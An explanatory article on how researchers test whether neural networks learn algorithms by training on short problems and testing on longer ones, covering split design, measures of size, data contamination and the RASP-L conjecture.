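# Testing algorithmic generalisation with separate training and test lengths

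## What the test compares, and what counts as having learned an algorithm

Length generalisation is success on problems larger than any in the training set. Researchers test for it by training a model on small instances of a task with an exact answer, such as adding, sorting or scheduling, and then scoring it on larger instances. They often take a high score as a sign that the model has learned an algorithm, because a procedure such as column addition works on numbers of any length. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) calls length generalisation a natural test of whether a model has robustly learned the underlying pattern. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) more cautiously calls it an indication. The strength of this evidence depends on what else the model could have learned that would produce the same score.

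Addition is the usual example. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to add two whole numbers of up to 5 digits, then tested them on numbers of up to 20 digits. Every model scored 100% on 5-digit numbers. On 10-digit numbers, models with absolute position embeddings, which label each digit with its place in the sequence, scored 0%. The best models with relative position embeddings, which encode the distance between digits, scored 99.9% on those numbers. The top score was 98.3% at 15 digits and fell to 21.3% at 20.

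A model could have reached 100% on the 5-digit sums in several ways. It could hold a table of sums. It could add column by column from the right, carrying a 1 whenever a column reaches 10. Or it could use a shortened version of that method, which checks only the five columns to the right of a column to decide whether a 1 carries into it. This five-column rule gives the right sum for every pair of numbers of up to 5 digits, because no column has more than five to its right. For 9,999,999,999 + 1 it gives 9,999,000,000, because the carry has to pass through all ten digits and the rule drops it at the seventh from the right.

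Testing at the training length is enough to exclude the table. Jelassi and colleagues took the first number of each training pair from a fixed list of 5,000, so the model had seen the first number in at most about one test pair in twenty, and a table could not have supplied the other answers. Longer numbers are needed to exclude a procedure tied to particular places. Jelassi and colleagues attribute the 0% to such a procedure. They argue that a model with absolute positions has to learn addition separately for each place, so after training on 5 digits it has no rule for a sixth. Longer random sums are nearly useless for excluding the five-column rule, because it gets only about 2 in 100,000 random 10-digit pairs wrong.

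### Splitting the problems by size

A split is length-disjoint if no problem size appears in both the training set and the test set. The test is extrapolation if every test size is larger than every training size, as with training on 1 to 5 digits and testing on 6 to 20. It is interpolation if the test sizes lie between training sizes, as with training on lists of 5, 6, 9 and 10 items and testing on 7 and 8. Only extrapolation measures length generalisation, because a rule that fails just above the largest training size can still pass an interpolation test without error. If a study describes its lengths only as "disjoint", readers can't tell which kind of test it used.

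The boundary between training and test lengths needs some care. *The Imitation Game* (2025) illustrates length generalisation with a model that trains on sums of 10–30 digits and does well on sums of 30–50 digits, so the two ranges overlap at 30.

A test problem is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training problems, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Here, the distributions differ in problem size. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) sets the boundary at the largest size seen in training and adds an "extreme" category for sums of more than 100 digits.

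Ideally nothing changes between training and test except size. Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*, make this a formal condition: every basic element and every operation in the test problems must also occur in the training problems. Under that condition they say that a model M generalises algorithmically on a task T if

Pr[M(x) = T(x)] > 1 − ε,

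where x is a random problem from the test distribution and ε is the error one is willing to tolerate.

Even if every test example is longer than the training examples for the same task, the model may have seen long inputs in other tasks. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers trained only on addition failed beyond the training length, but they coped with longer sums if they had also trained on longer examples of related tasks. The problem is worse for large language models because, as Ito and colleagues point out, it is unclear what their pretraining data contains.

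### Algorithm, heuristic and procedure

From here on, an algorithm means a single finite procedure that gives the correct answer for every valid input of every size. A heuristic is a rule that is often right on the sampled inputs but wrong on some valid inputs. The five-column rule is therefore a heuristic, even if it scores highly.

Learning theory has a matching standard called exact learning, which requires a learner to apply the rule correctly to every possible input. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) adopt this notion from the computer scientist Dana Angluin in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*. The inequality above is weaker because it permits errors on a share ε of the test problems, and those may be exactly the problems on which a heuristic and the algorithm disagree. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) defines length generalisation with a similar tolerance,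 but requires the error to stay low at every larger size once the training problems are large enough, which no experiment can check directly.

Researchers disagree about what a near-perfect score shows. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) takes the strict view that any accuracy below 100% on a task with exact answers proves that the model has learned a statistical pattern and not the rule. Zhou and colleagues do not expect perfection at every length, and attribute some of the loss to noisy training and finite numerical precision. They also allow that a model may have learned a program that is close to the right one but not identical. The strict view is right that a model that gets one sum wrong does not compute the addition function, but the model may still have a sound procedure. A bookkeeper who knows how to add still makes occasional mistakes in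 a long column, and such scattered errors look quite different from those of a rule that fails on every long carry.

A function pairs each input with its right answer, and a procedure is one way of getting from the input to that answer. Many procedures can compute the same function. A test score measures only whether a model's answers match the function on the inputs tested.

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, varying the random starting weights. All the models sorted random lists of 16 perfectly. The researchers then removed the second attention layer (attention passes information between positions in the sequence). Some models still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of others dropped to around zero, which showed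 that the models had been performing the same function on lists of 16 by two different procedures. On longer lists, the models that used both layers remained almost perfect and the others failed.

Even at the training length, the one-layer sorters could not sort a shuffled run of consecutive numbers. They scored perfectly only because such runs hardly ever turn up among random lists of 16. The more elaborate procedure is not always the more general one, though. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the models that needed only one attention layer did better on longer lists.

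### From longer problems to an algorithm

Many rules can fit the training sizes equally well but give different answers on longer inputs. The sorting models are one example. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives another, in which the same model, trained on the same data to roughly the same in-distribution loss, did well or badly on longer problems depending on settings such as the learning rate. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) cites an earlier result that length generalisation is generally impossible unless the model gets extra information, such as information about the task's symmetries.

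A rule tied to the training sizes fails outside them. Anil and colleagues saw this with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. In one experiment they kept every string at 30 bits and varied the number of ones, from 10 to 20 in training and from 1 to 30 in the test. Accuracy was 100% inside the training range and no better than guessing outside it. They suspect that the models counted the ones all at once and applied thresholds to the count, so that nothing learned from strings with 20 ones helped with strings with 21. A procedure that reads the bits from left to right and flips between "even" and "odd" at each one would also have worked outside the training range.

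Success beyond the training lengths counts against any rule tied to those lengths. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), 30 training runs fitted inputs of 1 to 40 symbols, and 27 of them stayed accurate up to length 500. Each of the 27 made at most one error on the 32 test inputs at each length, so accuracy never fell below 96.9%. A rule that covers only positions 1 to 40 could not explain these results. Networks that read positions fitted the same short inputs but failed on longer ones.

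To conclude that a model has learned an algorithm, one must also rule out every heuristic that works about as well on B as on A, and the test cannot do this. A heuristic that errs on a share p of random test problems gets n of them all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For the five-column rule and 10,000 random 10-digit sums, that probability is about 80%. A flawless result would therefore raise the odds of column addition against the five-column rule by a factor of only 1.25, though it would rule out a method that cannot handle a sixth digit.

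In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015), Kaiser and Sutskever introduced the Neural GPU, a network that repeatedly applies the same small operation along its input. They found that it generalised perfectly up to about 2,000 bits, the most they could test. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016), Price, Zaremba and Sutskever examined models that solved more than 99% of random additions far longer than those in training. The models typically failed when a carry had to run for more than 20 steps. In random binary numbers a carry runs k steps with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million at 20 steps, so random tests had not revealed the failure. Even after training on long carries in 20-digit numbers, the models usually handled a carry of length 20 but not one of length 30. Price and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the "true algorithm" as well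 as they had hoped.

Papazov and colleagues define two measures based on this experience. Probabilistic length generalisation is the largest number of digits at which a model makes no error on ten random pairs. Robust length generalisation also requires it to make no error on pairs such as 777 and 222, in which each number repeats a single digit. For binary addition, they credit the Neural GPU with at least 2,000 digits on the probabilistic measure and at most 20 on the robust one. Their own model, which learned from recorded steps of the calculation, reached 3,850 digits on both before memory ran out. Ten random pairs is a lenient test, since a model that is right 90% of the time would pass about one time in three. They do not claim proof for their own model either, because whether two programs of this type always behave alike is undecidable, meaning that no general method can settle it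 from the programs' descriptions.

Longer inputs exposed the faulty sorters because the sorting experiments draw numbers from a fixed range, so consecutive numbers become common as lists grow. They did not expose the faulty adders because long carries remain rare in random sums of any practical length. A test on larger random problems detects a heuristic only if those problems include enough inputs on which it fails. Otherwise someone has to construct a discriminating instance, a problem on which the algorithm and a named heuristic give different answers. For the five-column rule, one such instance is 9,999,999,999 + 1.

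### Early history of the test

Length tests are older than large language models, and researchers have since improved on the systems that got the early scores. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump around right", each with its sequence of actions. For the length split, Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, then the standard type for sequences, on all 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions, and tested them on the other 3,920, which need 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right, and the architecture that did best across all their experiments got 13.8%. On a random split the best score was 99.8%. The networks failed partly because they stopped too early, since telling the best one how long its output should be raised its score to 60.2%. The split also changed more than length, because some test commands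 joined phrases that had never occurred together in training. In 2022, Anil and colleagues extended length tests to language models. They trained models of 244 million to 64 billion parameters on parity strings of 10 to 21 bits (their appendix gives 3 to 20) and tested them on 3 to 40. For short programs that assign true or false to variables, they trained on lengths 3 to 8 and tested up to 19. Accuracy was near perfect at the training lengths and fell beyond them, and larger models did no better. Putting a few short worked examples in the prompt, with every step written out, did help, and a model could then follow up to 20 coin flips with far better than chance accuracy. Changes to the way a network represents position have since allowed models to handle much longer inputs. In *Position Coupling* (2024), training on sums of 1 to 30 digits was enough for sums of 200 digits.

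### Terms for experiments on language models

The steps that a language model writes out before its answer, which Anil and colleagues called a scratchpad, are now usually called a chain of thought. The token budget is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model may produce before it is cut off.

Many recent length tests concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check of the model's output determines the reward. The base model is the model before the training under study. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, for example, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on two puzzles: choosing the largest set of activities that do not overlap in time, and finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. Such puzzles can be scored on answer accuracy, which measures whether the final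 number is right, and on sequence accuracy, which measures whether the full list of chosen items is right.

Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, researchers draw k answers per problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of the k answers is correct, and self-consistency is the share for which the most common answer is correct. With 256 answers per scheduling problem, Alam and Rastogi's base model had a pass@k close to 100% for the final number but a self-consistency of about 24%. The final number was never above 16, so 256 attempts would often include it by luck. A length-only baseline measures how well guessing can score by giving the most common answer for a problem's size, using no other information about the problem. Heuristic amplification is training that raises the score by making a model apply an approximate rule more consistently,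 without giving it a correct procedure.

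## Choosing the measure of size and keeping the ranges apart

To build a length-disjoint split, a researcher chooses a measure of problem size, sets separate ranges for training and testing, and generates problems in each range. The researcher must then check that the two sets differ only in size and that the model has not already been trained on the test material in another form. The choice of measure affects all the later steps, because the size of most problems can be measured in several ways, and a split can separate the two sets on one measure while leaving another unchanged.

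### Several meanings of length

A sum gets longer if its numbers have more digits or if there are more numbers to add. Ito and colleagues use algebraic circuits to distinguish these two changes. A circuit is a diagram in which inputs feed into operations, each of which combines two values and passes on the result. Its size is the number of connections, which corresponds to the space the computation needs. Its depth is the longest path from an input to the final answer, which corresponds to the time. The circuit for adding two numbers has two connections and a depth of one, whether the numbers have one digit or a hundred. The circuit for adding three numbers has four connections and a depth of two.

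Size and depth can grow at different rates. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, and so 14 connections, in any order. Adding them one at a time gives a depth of seven, while adding them in pairs, and then adding the totals in pairs, gives a depth of three. Ito and colleagues relate depth to the number of layers in a transformer and size to the length of its context, so a test that demands much more of one may demand little more of the other. They propose measuring the gap between training and test problems separately for each property of the circuit instead of calling all of it "length".

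As Ito and colleagues acknowledge, these circuits do not show carrying, which is part of ordinary addition. When Jelassi and colleagues went from 5 digits to 20, the circuit stayed the same and only the values of its inputs changed. But a model that adds column by column would need four times as many steps, and carries could run four times as far. The natural measure of size depends on the model's procedure, which is what the test is meant to determine, so a cautious researcher will record more than one measure.

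The number of steps can grow while the input stays the same size. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) uses Conway's Game of Life, in which a fixed rule updates every cell of a grid at each step. Each problem consists of a starting grid and a step count, and the model has to produce the grid after that many steps. In one test, the model had to produce grids 1, 2, 3 and 10 steps beyond those in training.

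Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, also measured size by the computation rather than the question. They trained small transformers to evaluate expressions such as add(sum_of_squares(2, 3), double(4)), keeping only the last digit of each result. This expression takes 14 tokens to write and 100 to work out, because each function call adds its own steps. Some functions call themselves. Evaluating accum_sum(9, 0), which adds the numbers from 9 down to 1, takes nine such calls, while accum_sum(1, 0) takes one, although both expressions are six tokens long.

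Yang and colleagues split a pool of 500,000 such expressions in two ways. The first split used the length of the trace, the full record of the calculation. In their main example, the models trained on traces of up to 595 tokens and were tested on longer ones. The second used recursion depth, the largest number of calls open at the same time, with training problems up to a depth of 10 and test problems beyond it. The written expressions never had more than three levels of nesting, so splitting by nesting would have done little to separate training problems from test problems.

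Two models were tested on these splits. One wrote the whole trace as a single chain of thought and could read all of it. The other, a recursive model, opened a separate context, called the active frame, for each sub-calculation and passed only the answer back. On traces between half the threshold and the threshold, both scored 99.6%. On traces 1.25 to 1.5 times the threshold, the chain-of-thought model scored 24.5% and the recursive model 99.3%. Beyond five times the threshold, the chain-of-thought model scored 9.7%, roughly the same as guessing a digit, and the recursive model scored 76.4%.

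For the recursive model, though, a longer trace doesn't always mean a longer input, because it reads one frame at a time. Yang and colleagues checked this by measuring the widest frame in every problem. No training problem had a frame wider than 115 tokens, but some of the longest test problems did. Leaving those out raised the score on problems beyond five times the threshold from 76.4% to 85.0%, so wide frames explain some of the errors but not most. In the depth split, no test problem had a frame wider than the widest in training. The recursive model's success on deep problems is therefore evidence that it can chain more sub-calculations than it did in training, but not that it can read longer inputs.

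### Setting the ranges

Published tests use very different ranges. In *Attend or Perish*, Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) introduced AttentionSpan, a set of generated tasks with short problems for training and longer ones for testing. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) worked at a much larger scale, training on texts of tens of thousands of tokens and testing on up to four million. A harness is the software around a language model that determines what text each call to the model receives.

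The table shows two ratios for each test. The near ratio divides the smallest test size by the largest training size, and the far ratio divides the largest test size by the largest training size.

| Source | Task and unit | Training | Test | Near ratio | Far ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiegel and colleagues | Addition, digits per number | 1–4 | 5–10 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Spiegel and colleagues | Multiplication, digits per number | 1–3 | 4–6 | 1.3 | 2 |
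| Spiegel and colleagues | String reversal, characters | 1–10 | 11–50 | 1.1 | 5 |
| Spiegel and colleagues | Flip-flop, commands | 10 | 11–100 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Yang and colleagues | Expressions, trace tokens | up to 595 | above 595 | just over 1 | over 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GraphWalks, context tokens | up to 128K | 256K–1M | 2 | 8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ada-LEval, context tokens | 8K | 128K | 16 | 16 |
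| Zhang and colleagues | MRCRv2, context tokens | 32K–64K | 2M–4M | about 32 | about 64 |

Ratios let us compare how far tests reach even when they measure size in different units. A high score at a far ratio of 10 rules out more than the same score at 1.25, because an approximate rule can still work just past the boundary. The chain-of-thought model of Yang and colleagues still scored 79.0% on traces up to 1.25 times the threshold. If they had tested no further, its accuracy would have seemed to decline gradually, but it collapsed on longer traces.

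The near ratio also matters, because test sizes that begin just above the boundary show where accuracy starts to fall. If they begin at 32 times the training size, the fall could have started anywhere in between. A single average over all test sizes also hides where the fall starts, because the average depends on how many test problems lie close to the boundary. Yang and colleagues avoided this by scoring each band of sizes separately, although their smallest bands held only 72 and 159 problems.

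Equal length ratios can mean different increases in work. Going from 3 to 6 digits in a multiplication doubles the length of the numbers but raises the number of single-digit products from 9 to 36. The ratio for a whole task can also differ from the ratio for each part. In Zhang and colleagues' best-performing harness, the long text sits in a file-like store outside the model. The model writes code to search the text or cut it up, and it can hand pieces to further model calls. They call a task "locally in-distribution" when every call gets a familiar input that the model can solve, whether or not such an input was in the training data. On MRCRv2 and GraphWalks, a short program that solves the short version also solves the long one. The program's loop covers the extra length, so the network may read no more than it did in training.

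The training range also needs some variety. In AttentionSpan's flip-flop task, the model reads a list of commands that write, flip or ignore bits, and has to give the value of one bit at the end. Every training list has exactly 10 commands, so a rule tied to the tenth command would fit all of them. The fine-tuned models still scored 88–99% on the longer lists, but if they had failed, the narrow training range would have been an obvious possible cause.

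### Generating the problems

A poorly designed generator can produce mostly problems of the largest size in a range. When whole numbers are drawn evenly from 1 to 9,999, about 90% have four digits and fewer than one in a thousand has one. A model trained this way on "one to four digits" therefore gets mostly four-digit examples. *Extrapolation by Association* instead draws the length first, with every length equally likely, and then generates a problem of that length.

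A less obvious bias affects the kinds of problem within one size. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied it in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target, using each number once. For example, with 4, 3, 2 and 2, the player can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. A puzzle's size is the number of given numbers. The researchers trained models on puzzles with three and four numbers and tested them on puzzles with five and six.

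The usual generator picks a random arrangement of operations, fills in random operators and numbers, and keeps the puzzle if the result is a whole number from 1 to 99. A given puzzle of the form A + B + C + D can arise in 120 ways, from 24 orders of the numbers with five bracketings each, while one of the form A / (B − C / D) can arise in only one way. But the same four numbers can yield up to 24 different puzzles of the second form, so a generator that picks all arrangements and operators equally often produces the first form only five times as often overall, before any filtering.

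Filtering then favours addition and subtraction much more strongly. There are 9,801 ordered pairs of numbers from 1 to 99. The sum is also in that range for 4,851 of them, but the product is for only 473. Park and colleagues put the share that survives at about 50% for addition and subtraction and about 5% for multiplication and division, so multiplication and division are about a tenth as likely to appear. A model that is good at adding could score well on such a set but be poor at most other kinds of puzzle.

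The filter also complicates a length test, because the share of puzzles it removes depends on how many numbers each puzzle contains. Two random numbers from 1 to 99 add up to less than 100 about half the time, but four do so only about 4% of the time. The same generator therefore produces a different mix of puzzles at each size, and a change in the score may come from the mix rather than the size.

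Park and colleagues reversed the order of the steps, first choosing a pattern and then sampling numbers that fit it. They treat expressions that differ only in order or bracketing as the same pattern. Each pattern of a given size then turns up about equally often. This evens out the patterns that the generator starts from, but a solver does not always need the same pattern. For example, the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 2 also give 16 as 4 × (3 + 2 / 2), which is a different pattern from the one above.

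Even with this correction, larger puzzles differ from smaller ones in structure as well as length, because an expression with five numbers cannot have the same pattern as one with four. Park and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment that tested new arrangements at sizes within the training range. They removed A / B + C and every four-number pattern built on it from training, then tested the model on those patterns. They also point out that a four-number expression can be as shallow as a three-number one. Both (A + B) × (C + D) and (A + B) × C need two rounds of calculation, while A / (B − C / D) needs three. In their results, the shape of an expression predicted difficulty better than how many numbers it contained.

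### Keeping the rest the same

Some splits change two measures of size together. In AttentionSpan's value-assignment task, the model gets a table that pairs input symbols with output symbols and has to translate a string. Spiegel and colleagues train on tables of 5 pairs and strings of 5 symbols, then test on tables of 10–50 pairs and strings of 10–20 symbols. The fine-tuned models got at most about 1% of the test strings right, but this split doesn't show whether they failed because of the longer strings or the larger tables. Testing long strings with small tables, and short strings with large ones, would separate the two effects.

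The largest ratio in the table above has the same weakness. In MRCRv2, the model has to find particular passages, called needles, in a long text. Zhang and colleagues trained on texts with two needles and tested on texts that were 64 times longer and had eight. The extra needles make the task harder at any given length. In their other tasks, the training and test texts are more alike apart from length. For LongBenchPro, for instance, both the 32K-token training texts and the 256K-token test texts are in English.

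A bigger problem may bring in symbols that the model has never seen. The mazes in *Extrapolation by Association* are lists of numbered squares, and each number is its own token. A larger grid would have added numbers that the model had not been trained on, and the model would have failed for that reason alone. The researchers instead kept the grid at 8 by 8 squares and varied how many squares belonged to the maze, for example 16, 32 or all 64.

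The values in a problem can also move out of range while its length stays the same. In a second task, Shakhvalieva and colleagues gave their models three to eight numbers from 1 to 9 and the result of a calculation, and asked for the missing operators. In training, the results of the calculations lay between 0 and 101. An earlier model called HRM scored 92.0% on new problems with results in that range and 13.8% on problems with results from 102 to 201. Their own model fell from 96.3% to 71.2%. Both sets of problems had three to eight operands, but the split by value also changed the mix of operations, because eight numbers no larger than 9 add up to at most 72, so addition and subtraction alone can't give a result above 101.

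The way the model receives the problem also matters. Many tokenisers merge several digits or letters into one token, so the number of tokens does not grow in step with the number of digits. Spiegel and colleagues avoided this by making every character a separate token. Both of Yang and colleagues' models learned a separate embedding for each absolute position. The chain-of-thought model was trained on traces of at most 595 tokens, so it had no training on later positions. Yang and colleagues attribute its collapse to misleading cues elsewhere in the trace, and they found in separate experiments that such models do follow planted cues. The length split alone cannot distinguish this explanation from the lack of training on later positions.

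Larger problems usually need longer answers, so a fixed token budget would penalise them. Park and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens for problems with three or four numbers, 2,048 for five and 4,096 for six. When a test text did not fit into the context window of the plain language model in their comparison, Zhang and colleagues extended the window with a method called YaRN, so the model ran in a different configuration from the one it had in training.

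### Checking for overlap

If the size of a problem is a fixed property of its text, no problem can appear on both sides of a length-disjoint split, but near-copies can, depending on how size is measured. The addition generator in AttentionSpan can pad short numbers with zeros, so 0012 + 0034 would count as a four-digit sum if size were measured in characters. *Extrapolation by Association* defines the length of a sum as the number of digits in its longer number, so adding a one-digit number to a 32-digit number counts as a problem of length 32. A few such cases do no harm, but a test made up of them would be much easier than its stated length suggests.

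The training range needs its own held-out problems, since the score on them is the baseline for scores on longer problems. At the smallest sizes there may be too few problems to hold any back. There are only 100 sums of two single digits, and even a small training set will contain most of them. Held-out problems can also be reordered copies of training problems. In the missing-operator task, Shakhvalieva and colleagues split the problems by the collection of numbers they used, ignoring order, so that no test problem shared its collection with a training problem.

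The Game of Life experiment had two separate tests. One used the 15% of starting grids that were held out of training altogether, and the other used later steps of grids that were in training. The second test has a possible loophole, because many Game of Life patterns stop changing after a while, and the answer for a step beyond the training range is then the same as one the model has already seen. The model scored 66.1% inside the training range and 65.8% on average across the tests outside it. The scores would be this close if the model had learned a rule that carries over to later steps, but a large share of settled grids would also help to bring them together. Leaving out grids that no longer change would close the loophole.

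A problem can be new even if all its parts appeared in training. Yang and colleagues prove that if a model reads only the active frame, and is right on every frame in the training data, then it is right on any longer calculation made up of those frames. The proof doesn't cover new frames, and it would also hold for a model that had stored the answer to each frame in a table. When all values are reduced to one digit, the add operation has only 100 possible pairs of inputs, so a model could feasibly store them all. Testing whether the model computes the answer to each frame or remembers it would also require keeping some frames out of training.

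### Long inputs the model has already seen

A split controls only the data the researcher supplies. Spiegel and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained language models on sums of up to 4 digits and tested them on 5–10 digits, but the pretraining data almost certainly included longer sums, since they are common in internet text. If such a model succeeds, fine-tuning may have taught it a procedure that extends to longer numbers, or it may have brought out something the model had already learned from longer numbers in pretraining.

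Freshly generated problems solve only part of this. They prevent a model from reproducing memorised answers, which is a real danger with fixed test sets. Spiegel and colleagues cite evidence that BIG-Bench, a widely used collection of test tasks, had leaked into the training data of recent models. But even if a 10-digit sum is new, a model may have trained on thousands of others of the same length.

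The addition results in *Extrapolation by Association* showed that a model's practice on longer inputs can even come from a different task. The researchers trained six-layer transformers from random weights, so they knew everything the models had seen. Each model learned a main task on short inputs together with one or more auxiliary tasks on inputs up to twice as long.

| Main task | Longest in training | Auxiliary task | Longest in training |
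|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 16 digits | Adding without carries, and marking the carries | 32 digits |
| Addition | 16 digits | Subtraction | 32 digits |
| Addition | 8 digits | Multiplying by 3 with written steps | 16 digits |
| Copying a string | 16 characters | Recalling what followed a given piece of text | 32 characters |
| Reversing a string and switching its case | 16 characters | Reversing alone, and switching case alone | 32 characters |
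| Exploring a maze by depth-first search | 32 squares | Finding the shortest path | 64 squares |

The results for strings and mazes were similar to those for addition. Models trained with the auxiliary tasks could often do the main task up to the length of the auxiliary ones, and models trained without them could not. A researcher who looked only at the addition training data would have found no sum of more than 16 digits, and would have counted success at 32 digits as length generalisation.

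Longer inputs alone were not enough. Addition did not improve when the auxiliary task was to copy the first of the two numbers, which has the same format as addition but needs no arithmetic. String copying did not improve when the auxiliary task was to reverse strings. These controls are important because any longer auxiliary task also trains the model on later positions, and that alone could have explained the gain. As the gap in performance between the two tasks narrowed, they also came to depend on more of the same attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. This correlation doesn't show that sharing heads caused the gain.

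The effect was limited and unstable. Across five runs that differed only in their starting weights, some models learned to add longer numbers than those in their addition training and others did not. Within a run, accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits rose and fell during training. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, where neither task had been trained. The models had thus extended addition only to the lengths covered by the auxiliary task and had not learned a procedure for numbers of any length. In a further experiment, the researchers varied both training lengths from 4 to 256, and the main task kept up with the auxiliary task best when the auxiliary length was between half and twice the main length.

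They found a similar pattern with SmolLM-360M, a small language model whose developers published copies saved during pretraining. The researchers took copies saved between 160,000 and 2.56 million pretraining steps and fine-tuned them on short additions and short mazes. Copies with more pretraining could handle longer problems afterwards. Yet before fine-tuning, the model had scored close to zero on additions in this format, and the tokens for the maze squares did not exist until fine-tuning began. A base model's failure on a task therefore does not show that pretraining contributed nothing to its later success. The experiment also does not show that long inputs in pretraining caused the improvement, because more pretraining may improve a model in many other ways.

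The surest remedy is to train a model from random weights on data one controls completely, as in the first set of experiments. This test is informative only if the model masters the short problems. Spiegel and colleagues trained models from scratch for comparison, but these got only about 9% of the sums right even at 1–4 digits, so their failure on longer sums is weak evidence about what pretraining had added.

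## Which procedures carry over to longer inputs, and how much length is enough

Even when researchers control all the training data, small transformers generalise to longer inputs on only some tasks. One line of research tries to predict which tasks these will be, based on the procedure each task requires. Another studies how long the training inputs must be before success on them guarantees success at every length. The predictions have been fairly accurate on simple tasks, but the guarantees require far more data than experiments supply.

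### Procedures that suit a transformer

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed the RASP-L conjecture. RASP is a programming language whose operations match what a transformer can do, such as changing each token separately or letting each position gather information from earlier ones through attention. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot repeat a step as often as a long input requires. RASP-L is a narrower version meant to contain only what transformers learn easily. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but can't do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

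Under the conjecture, transformers that have fully learned a task at the training lengths are likely to generalise to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at every length and the solution has a simple RASP-L program. The training data must also be varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs. The conjecture is based on the idea that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data.

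Counting is an easy task by this standard. The model gets two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and an end marker. It writes the first number, then keeps adding one to the last number it wrote until it reaches the second. These steps are the same however long the sequence is. When Zhou and colleagues trained models on sequences of every length from 1 up to a maximum of 60 or more, the models were nearly perfect up to length 150, the longest tested.

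The set-up removed two other possible causes of failure. The given numbers also ranged from 0 to 155 in training, so the model had been trained to add one to every number it would need. The researchers also packed several sequences into each training input and shifted them along, so that training covered later positions. The test was therefore whether the model could keep applying a step it had learned for longer than it had in training. When all the training sequences had the same length, the models did not generalise at all. This is consistent with the requirement for varied data, because a rule that stops after a fixed number of steps would also have fitted those sequences.

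Computing parity by reading the bits from left to right takes one step per bit, which is too many for a transformer that has to answer immediately. The model could instead count all the ones in parallel, but Anil and colleagues suspected that this method caused their models' failures outside the training range. On strings at least five tokens longer than the training strings, the models did no better than chance.

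Parity became easier when Zhou and colleagues labelled each bit with a letter and trained the model to write down its running result. For the bits 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, the input is a0 b0 c1 d1 e0 and the model writes "+ c − d +". A plus sign means the number of 1s so far is even, and the sign flips at each 1. Each step requires only the last sign and the position of the next 1. With this format, all the models trained on up to 40 bits were perfect on 50 bits.

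For addition, the new format turns 54 + 37 = 91 into a5 b4 + a3 b7 = b1 a9. The letters show which digits belong in the same column. The answer starts with the units, so each carry is available before the digit that depends on it. With the letters but the usual digit order, models could add longer random numbers, but they failed on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. With reversed answers, most models trained on more than 40 digits solved these sums too. Addition in the usual order also has a RASP-L program, but a much longer one. Models also generalised in that format once the training data contained short and long carries in equal proportion.

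These formats leave the model less to learn, because the letters already show how the columns line up. But writing out steps can also make performance worse. When models had to find the most frequent symbol in a list, they did better answering directly, because the steps they had been taught to write had no short RASP-L program of their own.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the underlying idea at a fixed length. The model had to decide whether 20 bits were all ones. In training the last five always were, so the model could have ignored them without making a mistake there. But when a zero appeared among them in the test, the model still got every answer right. In RASP-L, searching the whole input for a zero takes one line, and leaving out the last five bits would take extra code. A rival theory, in which networks learn the polynomial of lowest degree that fits the data, predicts that the model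 would ignore the last five bits.

### A test on generated tasks

Zhou and colleagues chose their main tasks by hand, but Cheng generated tasks automatically in *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a master's thesis at the University of Washington. Cheng combined RASP-L operations and kept the shortest program for each distinct behaviour, which produced 1,382 tasks on strings of zeros and ones. Cheng sampled up to 30 tasks from each of seven levels of nesting, at most 143 in all, and trained six-layer transformers on 10,000 examples of each task, using strings of 21 to 30 bits. The models were perfect at those lengths. On strings of 1–20, 41–50 and 91–100 bits, 0% of outputs were fully correct, although in 13% of cases the only error was that the model did not stop. Cheng concludes that the results do not support the conjecture.

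Zhou and colleagues trained on every length from 1 upwards, while Cheng used only ten neighbouring lengths, and this difference matters for the conclusion. Keeping the shortest program for each behaviour also doesn't meet the need for varied data, because a still shorter program may match the task on strings of 21 to 30 bits and fail on others.

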